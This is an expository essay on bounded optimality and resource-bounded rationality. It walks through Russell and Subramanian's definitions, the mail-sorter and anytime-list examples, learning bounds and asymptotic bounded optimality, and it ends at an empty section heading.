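# Bounded optimality and mathematical theories of resource-bounded intelligence: how far they guide the design of real agents

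## Why does a theory of intelligence need to count the cost of thinking?

Theories of resource-bounded intelligence are mathematical accounts of how a system ought to choose its actions when choosing takes time and memory. Most come from artificial intelligence, and related ones come from economics, game theory and philosophy. They address a gap in the classical theory of rational choice, under which a rational decision-maker takes the option with the best expected outcome. The classical theory ignores the time and memory needed to work out which option that is. This omission is harmless when the choice is between a quarter and a dime, but it matters a great deal for anything that has to act before it can finish calculating.

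Leonard Savage, one of the main architects of the classical theory, recognized this problem. In a 1967 draft quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry, he imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the person already knows, so a fully rational bettor would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for "the cost of thinking", and suspected, but could not prove, that any such allowance would lead to paradox.

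### A chess player with a clock

In a tournament chess game, the player, human or machine, is the agent, and the board, the opponent and the clock make up its environment. At each instant the agent receives a percept, everything it can observe at that moment, and does something, even if it only continues thinking. Its *agent function*, or policy, maps every possible history of percepts to what the agent does next. This function is an abstract object, a table far too long to print, and it doesn't specify how to compute the entries.

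An *agent program* is code that produces such a table by running on a particular machine, the *architecture*. The table also records delays. If the program is still searching at a given instant, the entry for that instant is "no move yet". Every program therefore implements some agent function, but no program on that machine can implement a great many of the others, because the machine cannot produce the specified actions in time. Producing each action on time is a stricter requirement than computability, which only requires that some program eventually reach the answer.

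A utility function assigns a number to each way the whole history might go. For chess, the obvious choice is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The function is the designer's measure of success, and a good chess program may or may not represent it explicitly. The environment and the utility function together form the *task environment*.

Nobody knows in advance how the opponent will reply, so the agent should maximise *expected* utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A sharp move that wins six times in ten and otherwise loses has an expected utility of 0.6, which beats a quiet move that always draws. The probabilities reflect the agent's own beliefs, so a perfectly rational player can be ignorant of the opponent's plans, but it must choose the best move without delay.

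Suppose the player has six minutes left for ten moves and has already found a move worth 0.55. Five more minutes of search would find one worth 0.60, but would leave one minute for the remaining moves and a one in five chance of losing on time. Continuing to think is then worth 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48, which is less than 0.55, so the player should stop and move. With two hours on the clock, the same five minutes might have been worthwhile. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, warned computer scientists about comparing methods by running time alone, as they often do. Running time measures the resources a method uses, which is different from utility, because the effect of an extra minute on the result depends on the situation.

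Chess is a finite game, so a program can in principle find the best move in any position by following every continuation to the end, assuming best play on both sides. This method, called minimax search, is not hard to program. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), suggested that such a program might choose the right move but take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. A machine a million times faster would still be 10<sup>44</sup> times too slow. In a timed game, the program would run out of time long before the search ended. It would lose every game, and a program that moved at random could hardly do worse.

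Russell and Subramanian argue that the exhaustive chess program is incorrect, not just slow. A player that maximises expected points has to respond to everything it perceives, including the clock. The exhaustive program ignores the clock and, in a tournament, forfeits without making a move, so its agent function differs from the optimal one. Strong chess programs, which have long been better than the best human players, examine only a small fraction of the possible continuations.

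### Four standards of rationality

What should a designer aim at, then? Russell and Subramanian compared four candidate standards, which differ in what each one takes the best *of*.

*Perfect rationality*, the classical standard, requires an agent to take the best action at every instant, given what it has perceived, even if no machine could compute that action in time. No such agent exists outside trivial environments.

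The exhaustive chess program has *calculative rationality*, which means that it eventually returns the answer that would have been right when it began to deliberate. Russell and Subramanian thought that much of AI had worked to this standard. Researchers designed programs that would eventually reach the right answer, then used shortcuts and approximations to speed them up. Russell and Subramanian traced this approach to John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, who held that early AI research should concentrate on what a program can do in principle before what it can do in practice. They thought he was probably right about that early stage. But calculative rationality is of very little use as a guarantee about behaviour if the program finds its move only after the game has ended.

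*Metalevel rationality* requires an agent to optimise its deliberation. The chess program should use its limited time to examine whichever sequence of positions leads it to the best move. This standard does account for the time limit, but picking the best sequence is also a computation, and often a harder one than the chess problem itself. Approximations that need little computation help in practice, such as rules that limit how far ahead a chess program looks, but the standard doesn't explain why a designer should accept them.

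*Bounded optimality* applies the comparison to whole programs. A program is optimal if no other program that could run on this machine gets a higher average score against this population of opponents under this clock. Delays and oversights need no separate accounting because they already affect the score. An optimal program always exists because the machine can hold only a finite number of programs. Its eight megabytes of program memory is 2<sup>26</sup> bits, about 67 million, which allows at most 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Russell and Subramanian did not identify the optimal one.

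The bounded-optimal player will sometimes play a move that it would have recognized as a blunder with ten more seconds of thought, because a program that always took the extra ten seconds would do worse over the whole tournament.

### Simon and Good

The idea that limits on calculation belong in the definition of rationality goes back at least to *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955). Simon compared these limits to an animal's top speed, since both restrict what the organism can do and a theory of its choices has to take them as given. He proposed dropping the search for the best option, an approach later called *satisficing*. The decision-maker sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that meets it. For example, a person selling a house decides that $15,000 is enough and accepts the first offer at or above that figure.

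Simon experimented with two middle-game chess positions, where eight moves by each side allow roughly 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. Looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one cut the lines to examine to fewer than 100. Twenty-one years later, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon cited studies showing that expert players also seldom considered as many as 100 branches before moving and stopped searching once a move looked good enough.

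Simon worked out how high the aspiration level should be in the house example. The best price to hold out for today equals the expected sale price if the house stays unsold today and the seller sets prices optimally from tomorrow on. To calculate it, the seller needs almost complete knowledge of the odds of every future offer, which is the kind of knowledge satisficing was meant to do without. Simon's realistic seller starts with a high price and adjusts it after watching the offers. This is sensible and may well describe what people do, but there is no guarantee that another simple procedure wouldn't do better. Russell and Subramanian similarly objected that one can calculate optimal aspiration levels for certain problems, but the agent's design stays fixed throughout, so the theory provides no general method for building an agent.

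The mathematician I. J. Good approached the problem through decision theory. In 1971 he distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality from "type II", which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". He was thinking partly of chess programs, and proposed a fairly simple rule for deciding which positions to expand. Russell and Subramanian read type II rationality as the metalevel standard, while allowing that Good may have meant something broader. On their reading, a rule quick enough to use will fall short of the standard whenever it chooses a second-best line of thought, as any such rule sometimes will. Those lapses can't be justified if only the present move is judged, but they can be once the same rule has to serve for thousands of moves. For a program built to make a single decision in a single situation, they noted, type II rationality and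 bounded optimality are equivalent.

### Judging the program rather than the move

Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, went further and argued that the notion of rational action "does not make sense for bounded systems". AI had set out to define the rational action and then build systems that always choose it. Russell argued that for a bounded system, this amounts to asking what it should do when it cannot calculate what it should do, and that this question has no answer. We can only ask how to configure the system so that it does best on average over the decisions it will face.

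Comparing whole programs is appealing partly because it avoids a regress. If thinking takes time, the agent should decide how much to think, but that decision also takes time, and so on. When whole programs are compared, any time a program spends reasoning about its own thinking already affects its score, so it needs no separate treatment.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, argues that actions should still be assessed for rationality, separately from the methods that produce them. Suppose someone books a hotel by satisficing, and their criteria include a price under $150 and a location within five miles of a conference. They pass up an excellent $100 room six miles away and end up in a barely adequate one near the top of their price range. Thorstad judges the method rational but the booking irrational. Both are assessed directly by expected utility, and the cost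 of deliberating counts only in assessing the method. Thorstad adds that people confronted with such a booking would usually want to change it, which would be odd if a good method made all its results rational. On this view, the regress of deciding how to decide is harmless, because each level poses a legitimate problem of its own and real agents face only the first few levels.

Thorstad seems right that Russell's wording goes too far. There is a best move in a chess position whether or not the player can find it, and Russell and Subramanian's own definition of perfect rationality relies on such facts. But "always play the best move" is still useless as a specification, because no program can meet it, and Thorstad's argument doesn't provide engineers with a different target. Like Russell, Thorstad judges a way of deliberating by its expected utility, counting the resources it uses. They disagree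 about whether to call the bad booking irrational, which matters for praise and blame but much less for design.

### Which limits, and where to start

A resource-bounded agent may be short of time, as in chess played with a clock, or of memory. A limit on memory can change which behaviour is rational, as well as how closely an agent approaches it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. When unbounded players repeat the game a fixed number of times, the only equilibrium is to betray in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. An essentially cooperative equilibrium exists for these players as long as the number of states is less than exponential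 in the number of rounds.

Program length is a separate limit, since a very short program can fill a large memory and run forever. It matters most in work descended from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent. Data is another limit. Russell observed in 2017 that people often learn a new kind of object from one or two examples, while the learning systems of the day might need tens of thousands or millions. The classical theory handles scarce data by letting an agent that knows little spread its probabilities widely, but it has no comparable way to handle scarce computation, as with Savage's bettor, who doesn't know the digit of π despite having all the information needed to determine it.

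One can define an ideal agent with no limits and cut it down until it runs, or fix a machine and look for the best program it can hold. AI had mostly taken the first approach. Russell and Subramanian believed, but admitted they could not prove, that the simple designs which satisfy an ideal standard may be poor starting points for finding the best feasible program. Chess fits this belief poorly, because for decades the strongest programs were more or less minimax search stopped at some depth, with an estimate of the position in place of the true result.

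If we start from the machine, we at least know that some program can meet the standard we set. But the best program then depends on the machine and the task environment, and we may learn little from it. Russell and Subramanian discussed an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had asked how a philosophy department should choose its PhD students when it cannot weigh every application in full. They agreed with Dennett that the best procedure may be "neither elegant nor illuminating".

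## What is a bounded-optimal agent, and has anyone built one?

There may well be a best admissions procedure for Dennett's philosophy department and a best chess program that fits in eight megabytes, but nobody knows what either one is. Russell and Subramanian wanted at least one case where a designer could write down the best program and prove that no other program on the same machine does better. Eric Horvitz had used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987 for making the best use of limited reasoning resources, but a proof needed a more exact definition.

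### From percepts to the best program

Time is divided into ticks. At each tick, the agent receives a percept that depends on the environment's state, and acts. The state and the action together determine the next state. An agent function f takes all the percepts up to tick t and returns the action at tick t. For simplicity, Russell and Subramanian made each environment deterministic and represented the designer's uncertainty as a set of possible environments, with a probability for each. The designer of a chess program would have one environment for each way an opponent might play.

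The architecture M is an interpreter that runs the agent program l one tick at a time. At each tick, it takes the program, the program's working memory and the current percept, executes a finite number of instructions, and produces an updated memory and an action. If the program hasn't finished computing its next action, it produces a null action or repeats its last one. The action that comes right after a percept therefore need not be a response to it, and a slow program may be responding to a percept from fifty ticks earlier.

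Russell and Subramanian write Agent(l, M) for the agent function that l produces on M. If L<sub>M</sub> is the finite set of programs that the machine can run, the *feasible* agent functions are the ones those programs produce:

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L<sub>M</sub> }

Far fewer functions are feasible than computable. For example, a function that returns a million numbers in sorted order one tick after receiving them is computable. But it is not feasible on a machine that executes a thousand instructions per tick, because no program could read the whole list in time. A faster machine can make a function feasible, but computability does not depend on the machine's speed.

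To find the value of a program, V(l, M, E), one runs it on M in environment E and applies the utility function U to the resulting history. If the designer has a whole set of environments in mind, E stands for the set and V is the average over it, weighted by probability. A bounded-optimal agent is one whose program is

l<sub>opt</sub> = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L<sub>M</sub>

where "argmax" means the choice that makes the quantity after it as large as possible. The perfectly rational agent has an almost identical definition:

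f<sub>opt</sub> = argmax V(f, E), over all agent functions f

The two definitions differ only in the set of candidates. M doesn't appear in the second, and in interesting environments f<sub>opt</sub> usually lies outside Feasible(M).

Neither definition restricts how the program works internally. A bounded-optimal program need not plan or reason logically, and several programs may tie for best. The designer can also choose the machine, which determines L<sub>M</sub>. A machine that accepts only one simple kind of program leaves a much smaller set to search than a general-purpose computer, which can run an astronomical number of programs. Russell later recommended starting by solving the problem for very restricted machines in restricted environments.

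### A machine that runs lists

Russell and Subramanian's example was a machine that sorts mail. It scans the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to one of several bins or a reject bin. The next letter comes whether or not the machine is ready. Engineers use optimal control theory to solve a similar problem when they derive the best controller for an industrial plant, but they treat the controller as more or less instantaneous. For the mail sorter, the controller's computing time is the main difficulty.

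Each letter is an *episode*, which ends when the machine takes a single action. The environment then resets, and the next letter comes at random from the same distribution, whatever the machine did with the previous one. Total utility is the sum of the utilities from all the letters. A program that does better per letter on average therefore also does better over the whole run, so the designer can study one letter at a time.

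The programs are ordered lists of *decision procedures*, such as a neural network that reads zip codes. The theory uses only two facts about each procedure, its run time, t<sub>i</sub>, and its quality, q<sub>i</sub>, which is the expected reward from acting on its recommendation. The machine runs the procedures one after another on the same input. When time runs out or the list ends, it follows the recommendation of whichever finished procedure has the highest quality. Such a list is a simple anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any moment and which tends to give better answers the longer it runs.

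The best list depends on the kind of time pressure. Russell and Subramanian proved that if the designer knows the deadline, the best list has a single procedure, the highest-quality one that finishes in time. Adding others doesn't help, because the machine will act on only one recommendation and the designer already knows which one.

Similar reasoning applies if each second of delay has a fixed cost c, as when a taxi waits with its meter running. The best program is then the single procedure with the largest value of q<sub>i</sub> − ct<sub>i</sub>. A fixed cost per second can only be an approximation for fairly short delays, because utilities have a finite range and the total cost would eventually exceed it.

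A longer list can be worth having when the deadline is random. Russell and Subramanian assumed that the designer knows P(t), the probability that the deadline has come by time t. They also assumed that the machine receives a signal, called a *herald*, when time is up, and can still act on the best answer it has. In the mail sorter, the herald is the arrival of the next letter. They didn't treat the case without a herald, which they illustrated with an author who keeps embellishing a paper and risks being scooped.

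### Three procedures and ten seconds

Russell and Subramanian illustrated the random deadline with three procedures. The first has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, the second has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and the third has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds.

If the machine runs all three in that order, they finish at 2, 7 and 14 seconds. The deadline falls before 2 seconds with probability 0.2, and the machine gets nothing. It falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5, for a reward of 0.2, and between 7 and 10 seconds with probability 0.3, for a reward of 0.5. The 7-second procedure never gets to finish. The expected reward is

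0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

The 5-second procedure on its own beats the deadline half the time, and 0.5 × 0.5 is also 0.25. So running all three is no better than running that one. The same arithmetic gives the value of every list in increasing order of run time:

| Procedures in the list | Finishing times | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second | 2 | 0.16 |
| 5-second | 5 | 0.25 |
| 7-second | 7 | 0.21 |
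| 2-second, 5-second | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| 2-second, 7-second | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
| 5-second, 7-second | 5, 12 | 0.25 |
| all three | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 |

A *performance profile* makes the reason for the tie easier to see. It gives the quality of a program's answer as a function of when the program is interrupted. For a list of procedures, the profile is a staircase that stays flat while a procedure runs and steps up when a better one finishes. If the deadline is uniformly distributed, the program's value is proportional to the area under the staircase, up to the last possible deadline.

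Running the 2-second procedure before the 5-second one, instead of running the 5-second one alone, gives the machine an answer of quality 0.2 between 2 and 5 seconds, when it would otherwise have none. This adds an area of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. But between 5 and 7 seconds the machine has an answer of quality 0.2 instead of 0.5, which takes away 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The gain and the loss cancel because the two procedures offer the same quality per second, so running the quick one first helps only if its quality is above 0.2. At quality 0.3, it would raise the value from 0.25 to 0.30, and at quality 0.1, it would lower the value to 0.20.

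The best choice changes if the designer knows the deadline. The 2-second procedure is best for a deadline of at least 2 but less than 5 seconds, the 5-second procedure for at least 5 but less than 7, and the 7-second procedure for 7 or more. The 7-second procedure added nothing to the full list when the deadline was random, but it is worth 0.7 when the deadline is known to be long enough. It is also best if there is no deadline but each second reduces a procedure's value by 0.05, because the three procedures are then worth 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35.

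Suppose instead that the deadline still varied between episodes, but a signal announced it at the start of each one. Picking the right procedure every time would give an average score of 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.37. That is almost 50% more than the best list achieves, so the machine mainly lacks information about the deadline here. A fixed list couldn't use the announcement, though, because it runs the same procedures in the same order every time.

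### Finding the best list

With three procedures, one can check every list by hand. For longer lists, Russell and Subramanian began by comparing performance profiles. If one program's profile is at least as high as another's at every moment, that program is at least as valuable, whatever the distribution of deadlines. Suppose a list contains a procedure that comes after one of higher quality. The machine would never follow the lower-quality procedure's recommendation, and deleting that procedure lets every later one finish sooner. So some optimal list has its procedures in increasing order of quality. By a similar argument, their run times also increase.

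Adding a higher-quality procedure at the end of a list never hurts, because the machine keeps its current answer until the new one is ready. That is why the 7-second procedure did no harm at the end of the list of three.

The designer therefore only has to decide which procedures to include. With 40 procedures that still leaves 2<sup>40</sup> possible lists, about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian avoided checking them all by using dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller ones. Number the procedures in increasing order of quality, and let S(i, t) be the highest value of any list that ends with procedure i finishing at time t. Then

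S(i, t) = max [ S(k, t − t<sub>i</sub>) + (q<sub>i</sub> − q<sub>k</sub>)(1 − P(t)) ], over all k < i

Here k is the procedure just before i. If there isn't one, k = 0, and both the quality and the value are zero. The procedures before i must finish at time t − t<sub>i</sub>, and their value is already in the table. When procedure i finishes, the quality of the machine's answer rises from q<sub>k</sub> to q<sub>i</sub>. The machine benefits from this rise only if the deadline hasn't come, which has probability 1 − P(t).

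In the example, the 2-second procedure alone gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Adding the 5-second procedure, which then finishes at 7 seconds, raises the quality by 0.3 with probability 0.3, for a total of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. The 7-second procedure would finish at 14 seconds, always after the deadline, so it adds nothing.

If there are n procedures and their run times add up to L, the table has about n × L entries, and each entry requires comparing up to n possible predecessors. The total work is therefore O(n²L), meaning it grows at most in proportion to n²L. For 40 procedures with run times of 1, 2, 3, and so on up to 40 seconds, L is 820 and n²L is about 1.3 million, far less than a trillion.

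The factor L is a problem because recording run times to the millisecond instead of the second makes the table a thousand times larger. Russell and Subramanian found methods that don't depend on L for some common distributions. If the deadline is distributed exponentially, or uniformly over a period longer than the total of all the run times, the method takes O(n²) time. If the uniform period is shorter, it takes O(n³). In the general case, rounding the numbers gives a good approximation in reasonable time.

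### The simulated mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian then tried the method on a simulated mail sorter. A real system of the time used a single neural network on a chip, but they supposed that the designer could choose from 40 networks, with run times of 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that a network that runs for t seconds reads a proportion 1 − e<sup>−0.9t</sup> of zip codes correctly, so a 1-second network is right 59% of the time, a 2-second network 83%, and a 6-second network more than 99%. A correctly sorted letter scored 1 and a missorted one 0. The machine could also reject a letter instantly, and it did so if the next letter came before any network had finished.

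The optimal list was compared with three policies that each used a single network. The first used the best single network for the given distribution of arrival times. The second used a network whose run time equalled the average gap between letters, so it would finish in about half of all cases. The third used a network fast enough to finish in 90% of cases, which is roughly what a cautious engineer might do without any theory.

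Performance was a weighted combination of accuracy, rejection rate and speed. Performance per second peaked at about six letters a minute for both the optimal list and the best single network. At that rate, the list did about 7% better than the single network, with no extra hardware.

The 90% policy did poorly when the average gap between letters was 3 seconds or less, but caught up with the best single network once the gap exceeded 4 seconds. The 50% policy did well only at gaps of up to 2 seconds, and was far behind at gaps above 5 seconds. This is partly because slower networks are hardly more accurate beyond about 6 seconds, so waiting for one means missing half the letters for little gain in accuracy.

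At slower arrival rates, the list's advantage came mainly from rejecting fewer letters, because a quick network at the front nearly always produced an answer before the next letter came. When letters arrived only 1 to 4 seconds apart, a few short networks were more useful than a single longer one.

Russell and Subramanian also kept the average gap between arrivals at 20 seconds but made the arrival times increasingly variable. The optimal list was largely unaffected, while the best single network fell further behind. They concluded that a bounded agent facing unexpected demands should have a range of default behaviours, from quick and crude to slow and sophisticated.

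That advice is probably more useful than the 7% gain, whose size depends on an accuracy curve that Russell and Subramanian assumed and on how they weighted accuracy against rejection and speed. The robustness should carry over to other settings more easily, because it comes from having a tolerable answer early and improving it if time allows.

### Learning the procedures

So far we have assumed that the designer has a set of procedures of known quality. Russell and Subramanian also considered the case where a learning algorithm has to supply the procedures. Their scheme uses training episodes to learn one procedure for each possible run time, and estimates the quality of each. It then uses the estimates to build a list of procedures by the methods above.

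There are two ways to lose value. The learned procedure for a given run time may be worse than the best possible one, by at most ε. And the estimate of its quality may be off by up to ε<sub>q</sub> in either direction. Russell and Subramanian proved that the resulting program l satisfies

V(l<sub>opt</sub>, M, E) − V(l, M, E) ≤ ε + 2ε<sub>q</sub>

with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ<sub>q</sub>). Here m is the number of procedures in the optimal list, and δ and δ<sub>q</sub> are the chances that a given procedure or a given estimate misses its target. If ε is 0.02, ε<sub>q</sub> is 0.01, both failure probabilities are 0.01 and the optimal list has three procedures, the learned program is within 0.04 of the optimum with probability above 0.94.

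The proof starts with the optimal list and replaces each ideal procedure with the learned one of the same run time. The value of a list is a weighted average of qualities, so this lowers the value by at most ε. The algorithm may choose a different list, but only if its estimated value is at least as high as the new list's. The new list may be up to ε<sub>q</sub> better than its estimate, and the chosen one up to ε<sub>q</sub> worse, so choosing by estimates lowers the value by at most another 2ε<sub>q</sub>. These bounds don't grow with the length of the list.

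The stated probability looks slightly too generous. The algorithm chooses from all the learned procedures and is especially likely to pick one whose quality it has overestimated. To be safe, the estimates should be accurate for every learned procedure, including those outside the optimal list. More training episodes would easily fix this without affecting the bound on the loss.

The assumptions about learning are a more serious restriction. The theorem requires a language of procedures in which an algorithm can reliably find a procedure close to the best one without knowing the form of the correct rule. Computer scientists call this *agnostic learning*, and Russell and Subramanian cite a proof by Kearns, Schapire and Sellie that it is possible for some languages. The designer still has to know the run times and the distribution of deadlines. Future episodes must also come from the same distribution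 as the training episodes, so the guarantee would not cover a mail sorter that learned on typed addresses and then received handwritten ones.

### What the construction leaves out

The simulated mail sorter meets the formal definition of a bounded-optimal agent because its machine can run only lists of procedures, and its program is the best list. But an ordinary computer could run the same networks under other kinds of program, such as one that checks how legible the handwriting is and then chooses a network to suit. The proof doesn't rule out that such a program would do better. Russell and Subramanian acknowledged that they had exhibited "only very simple agents" and thought strict bounded optimality would be hard to reach with richer sets of programs. This was one reason they proposed a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which allows for a constant factor in the machine's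 speed or memory.

Within the lists, every procedure is a black box with one average quality. It returns a recommendation without a measure of confidence, so the machine can't stop early on an easy letter. Later research on real-time systems relaxed this assumption with classifiers that can return "I don't know". In *Optimally ordering IDK classifiers subject to deadlines*, Baruah, Burns and colleagues (2022) worked out the best order in which to run such classifiers. They also had a different goal, which was to minimize the average running time while classifying every input before a known deadline.

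In one of their examples, four classifiers take 1, 3, 6 and 8 units of time and succeed on 50%, 80%, 99% and 100% of inputs, and each slower one handles everything the faster ones can. With a deadline of 8, there is time only for the slowest classifier. With a deadline of 9 or 10, the system should try the fastest one first, which cuts the average time from 8 units to 5. With a deadline of 12, it should run the 1-unit, 3-unit and 8-unit classifiers, for an average of 4.1. At 16, the 6-unit classifier replaces the 3-unit one, and the average is 4.08. So a sequence can be useful even when the deadline is known, provided finishing early is worth something and the system can tell when it has finished.

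Baruah and colleagues also used dynamic programming. For a deadline D, their method takes on the order of n²D steps for examples like this one, or nD steps if the classifiers succeed or fail independently.

Abdelzaher, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Scheduling IDK classifiers with arbitrary dependences*, applied the approach to measurements from nine real classifiers, which used sound, ground vibration or video to detect hostile forces on a battlefield. They ran the classifiers on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, and required a confident answer for at least 95% of inputs. The best sequence used three classifiers, took 10.9 milliseconds on average and gave a confident answer for 95.7% of inputs. The most successful single classifier took 17 milliseconds and gave a confident answer for 91%.

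The measurements are very different from the mail sorter's smooth curve. The slowest classifier, a video model, took more than three seconds and gave confident answers for only 30% of inputs, while a small network that took 4 milliseconds gave them for about 60%. The classifiers also tended to fail together. The two that used only sound were strongly correlated, so running one after the other helps less than their separate success rates suggest.

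To account for this, Abdelzaher and colleagues needed a probability for every combination of successes and failures. With nine classifiers there are 512 combinations, and they had only 1,800 samples, far fewer than the hundred per combination they considered ideal. In a separate test with image classifiers and 50,000 samples, the average run times came within 3% of the predictions.

A designer can also choose the order of the steps inside a procedure. A random forest is a classifier that combines the answers of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of simple tests to an input. Earlier anytime versions could stop only after completing a whole tree. *Jump Like A Squirrel* (2026) allows stopping after any step in any tree, and looks for the order of steps with the highest mean accuracy. If interruption is equally likely at every step, this is the same as maximising the area under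 the performance profile. Finding the best order takes exponential time, but a much faster heuristic reaches about 94% of the best order's performance. Russell and Subramanian's efficient algorithm relied on summarising each procedure with two numbers, which isn't possible for the steps inside a forest.

The assumption of independent episodes also excludes many tasks. A chess player who spends five minutes on one move has five minutes less for the rest of the game, so the moves can't be separate episodes. Each frame from a self-driving car's camera closely resembles the one before, so a sensible program would use its last answer. Abdelzaher and colleagues kept the assumption and treated each classification as a separate job.

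Finally, a separate algorithm does the learning in advance, outside the agent, and the time it takes doesn't count against the program's value. An agent that learns while it works has to use some of its limited computation for learning, and its actions may change which episodes it encounters later. Russell and Subramanian suspected that if the program is too small, such an agent may have no stable best configuration. It would have to plan for a shorter horizon and rewrite itself whenever its current program became obsolete.

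## Can the theory avoid depending on one particular machine?

A bounded-optimal program is the best one for a particular machine, and a slightly faster machine may need a different program. Suppose the deadline in the example with three procedures is known to be 6 seconds. The best program is then the 5-second procedure, worth 0.5. On a 20% faster chip, the 7-second procedure takes 5.8 seconds, so it becomes the best program, worth 0.7, while the old one is still worth 0.5. A designer who had proved the old program optimal would have to start again after the upgrade.

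Russell and Subramanian looked for a remedy in complexity theory, which studies how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of the problem. Complexity theorists care whether sorting n items takes time proportional to n² or to n log n, but they do not count it as an advance when a programmer replaces "multiply by 2" with a slightly quicker instruction. Because they ignore constant factors, their results hold on many different machines, and other researchers can build on those results.

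### A standard with some slack

Asymptotic bounded optimality (ABO) gives agents the same slack. Let kM be the machine M made k times faster, or given k times as much memory. A program l is *average-case ABO* on M if there is some constant k for which

V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E), for every program l′

So l may need better hardware to match its rivals, but only by a fixed factor. With the 6-second deadline, the 7-second procedure is ABO on both chips, since it needs a k of only 7/6 on the old one. The 2-second procedure is ABO on neither, because more speed wouldn't raise its quality above 0.2. The 5-second procedure is ABO on the old chip but not on the new one, so this standard still depends partly on the machine.

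The *worst-case* definition needs a measure n of how complex an environment is, such as the number of cities on a travelling salesman's route. Let V*(l, M, n, E) be the lowest value that l gets in any environment of complexity n. Then l is worst-case ABO if there are constants k and n<sub>0</sub> for which

V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E), for every program l′ and every n > n<sub>0</sub>

The condition on n means that the program may do badly on small problems.

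In ordinary complexity theory, giving a slow algorithm a faster machine is equivalent to giving it more time. The two differ for an agent, so k multiplies the machine's speed. An agent program controls when it stops deliberating, so allowing it to run k times longer might change nothing, and the environment would keep changing while it ran. Russell and Subramanian considered slowing down the whole environment a less realistic version of the same idea.

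They also proved that the usual notion of an optimal algorithm is a special case. An algorithm is optimal in the classical sense if, on large enough inputs, its worst-case running time T is at most k times the worst-case running time T′ of any rival. In the corresponding agent task, the program receives its input at the start. Its utility is u(T) for a correct answer, where u is positive and falls as T grows, and zero for a wrong one. On a machine k times faster, the program takes time T/k, so it does at least as well as its rival if u(T/k) ≥ u(T′). This holds exactly when T ≤ kT′, which is the classical condition.

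### One program for every deadline

An ABO program may still suit only one kind of time pressure. Russell and Subramanian wanted a *universal* program, which would be ABO for a family of utility functions that rank the actions the same way and differ only in how they penalise delay.

Their construction starts with a time ε shorter than the run time of any useful program. The designer finds a good program for each of the fixed deadlines ε, 2ε, 4ε, 8ε and so on. The universal program runs these programs one after another and keeps the best answer so far.

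To see how much faster the machine must be, suppose that a rival on machine M has an answer at time t. Deadlines double, so one of them, d, is at least t but less than 2t. The program built for d had at least as much time as the rival, so its answer is at least as good. The universal program first runs all the earlier programs, whose deadlines of d/2, d/4 and so on add up to less than d. The whole series therefore takes less than 2d, which is less than 4t. On a machine four times faster, it finishes before t.

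Rounding up to the next deadline and the earlier runs each contribute a factor of two. If the component programs are only ABO, with constants k<sub>j</sub>, the total factor becomes four times the largest k<sub>j</sub>, but an endless series of deadlines may not have a largest k<sub>j</sub>.

For the three procedures, take ε to be 1 second. Nothing useful finishes by the 1-second deadline. The 2-second procedure is best for the deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and the 7-second procedure for 8 seconds and beyond. The universal program therefore runs the 2-second procedure twice and then the 7-second one. On a machine four times faster, these finish at 0.5, 1 and 2.75 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, as before, the expected reward is

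0.225 × 0.2 + 0.725 × 0.7 = 0.5525

| Program | Machine | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Best program | M | 0.25 |
| Universal program | M | 0.16 |
| Universal program | 4M | 0.5525 |
| Best program | 4M | 0.5775 |

The best program on the fast machine is the 7-second procedure alone, which finishes at 1.75 seconds and scores 0.825 × 0.7 = 0.5775. The universal program scores lower only because it runs the 2-second procedure twice.

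The theorem guarantees only that the universal program on 4M does at least as well as the best program on M, which scores 0.25 here. The universal program scores well above this, but most of the improvement comes from the faster hardware. On M itself, the 7-second procedure would finish at 11 seconds, after the last possible deadline, so the universal program would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, about a third less than the best program. The theorem doesn't limit this loss. With a known deadline and a single procedure that takes almost all of the available time, the universal program could score zero. The factor of four is also a worst case, and in this example a machine a third faster would have been enough.

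With so few procedures, the doubling isn't necessary. The 7-second procedure alone, on a machine 3.5 times faster, finishes at 2 seconds, before any program on M has an answer. But the mail sorter's 40 networks take from 1 to 40 seconds, so the slowest would need a machine 40 times faster to match the quickest. The doubling construction still needs a machine only four times faster, however wide the range of deadlines.

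Russell and Subramanian tried the construction on the simulated mail sorter. At every arrival rate they tested, the universal program on a machine four times faster had higher throughput and accuracy than the optimal program on the original machine. This result confirms the theorem but again compares a fast machine with a slow one.

The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal (a "herald") announces the deadline, the program stops then. If there is no herald and each second lowers the result's value by a fixed amount, the right time to stop depends on that amount. The designer then has to supply an aspiration level, which is the quality that an ABO program designed for that rate of loss would reach. Like Simon's house seller, the designer needs to know a good deal about the best solution to set this level.

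### Interruptions and contracts

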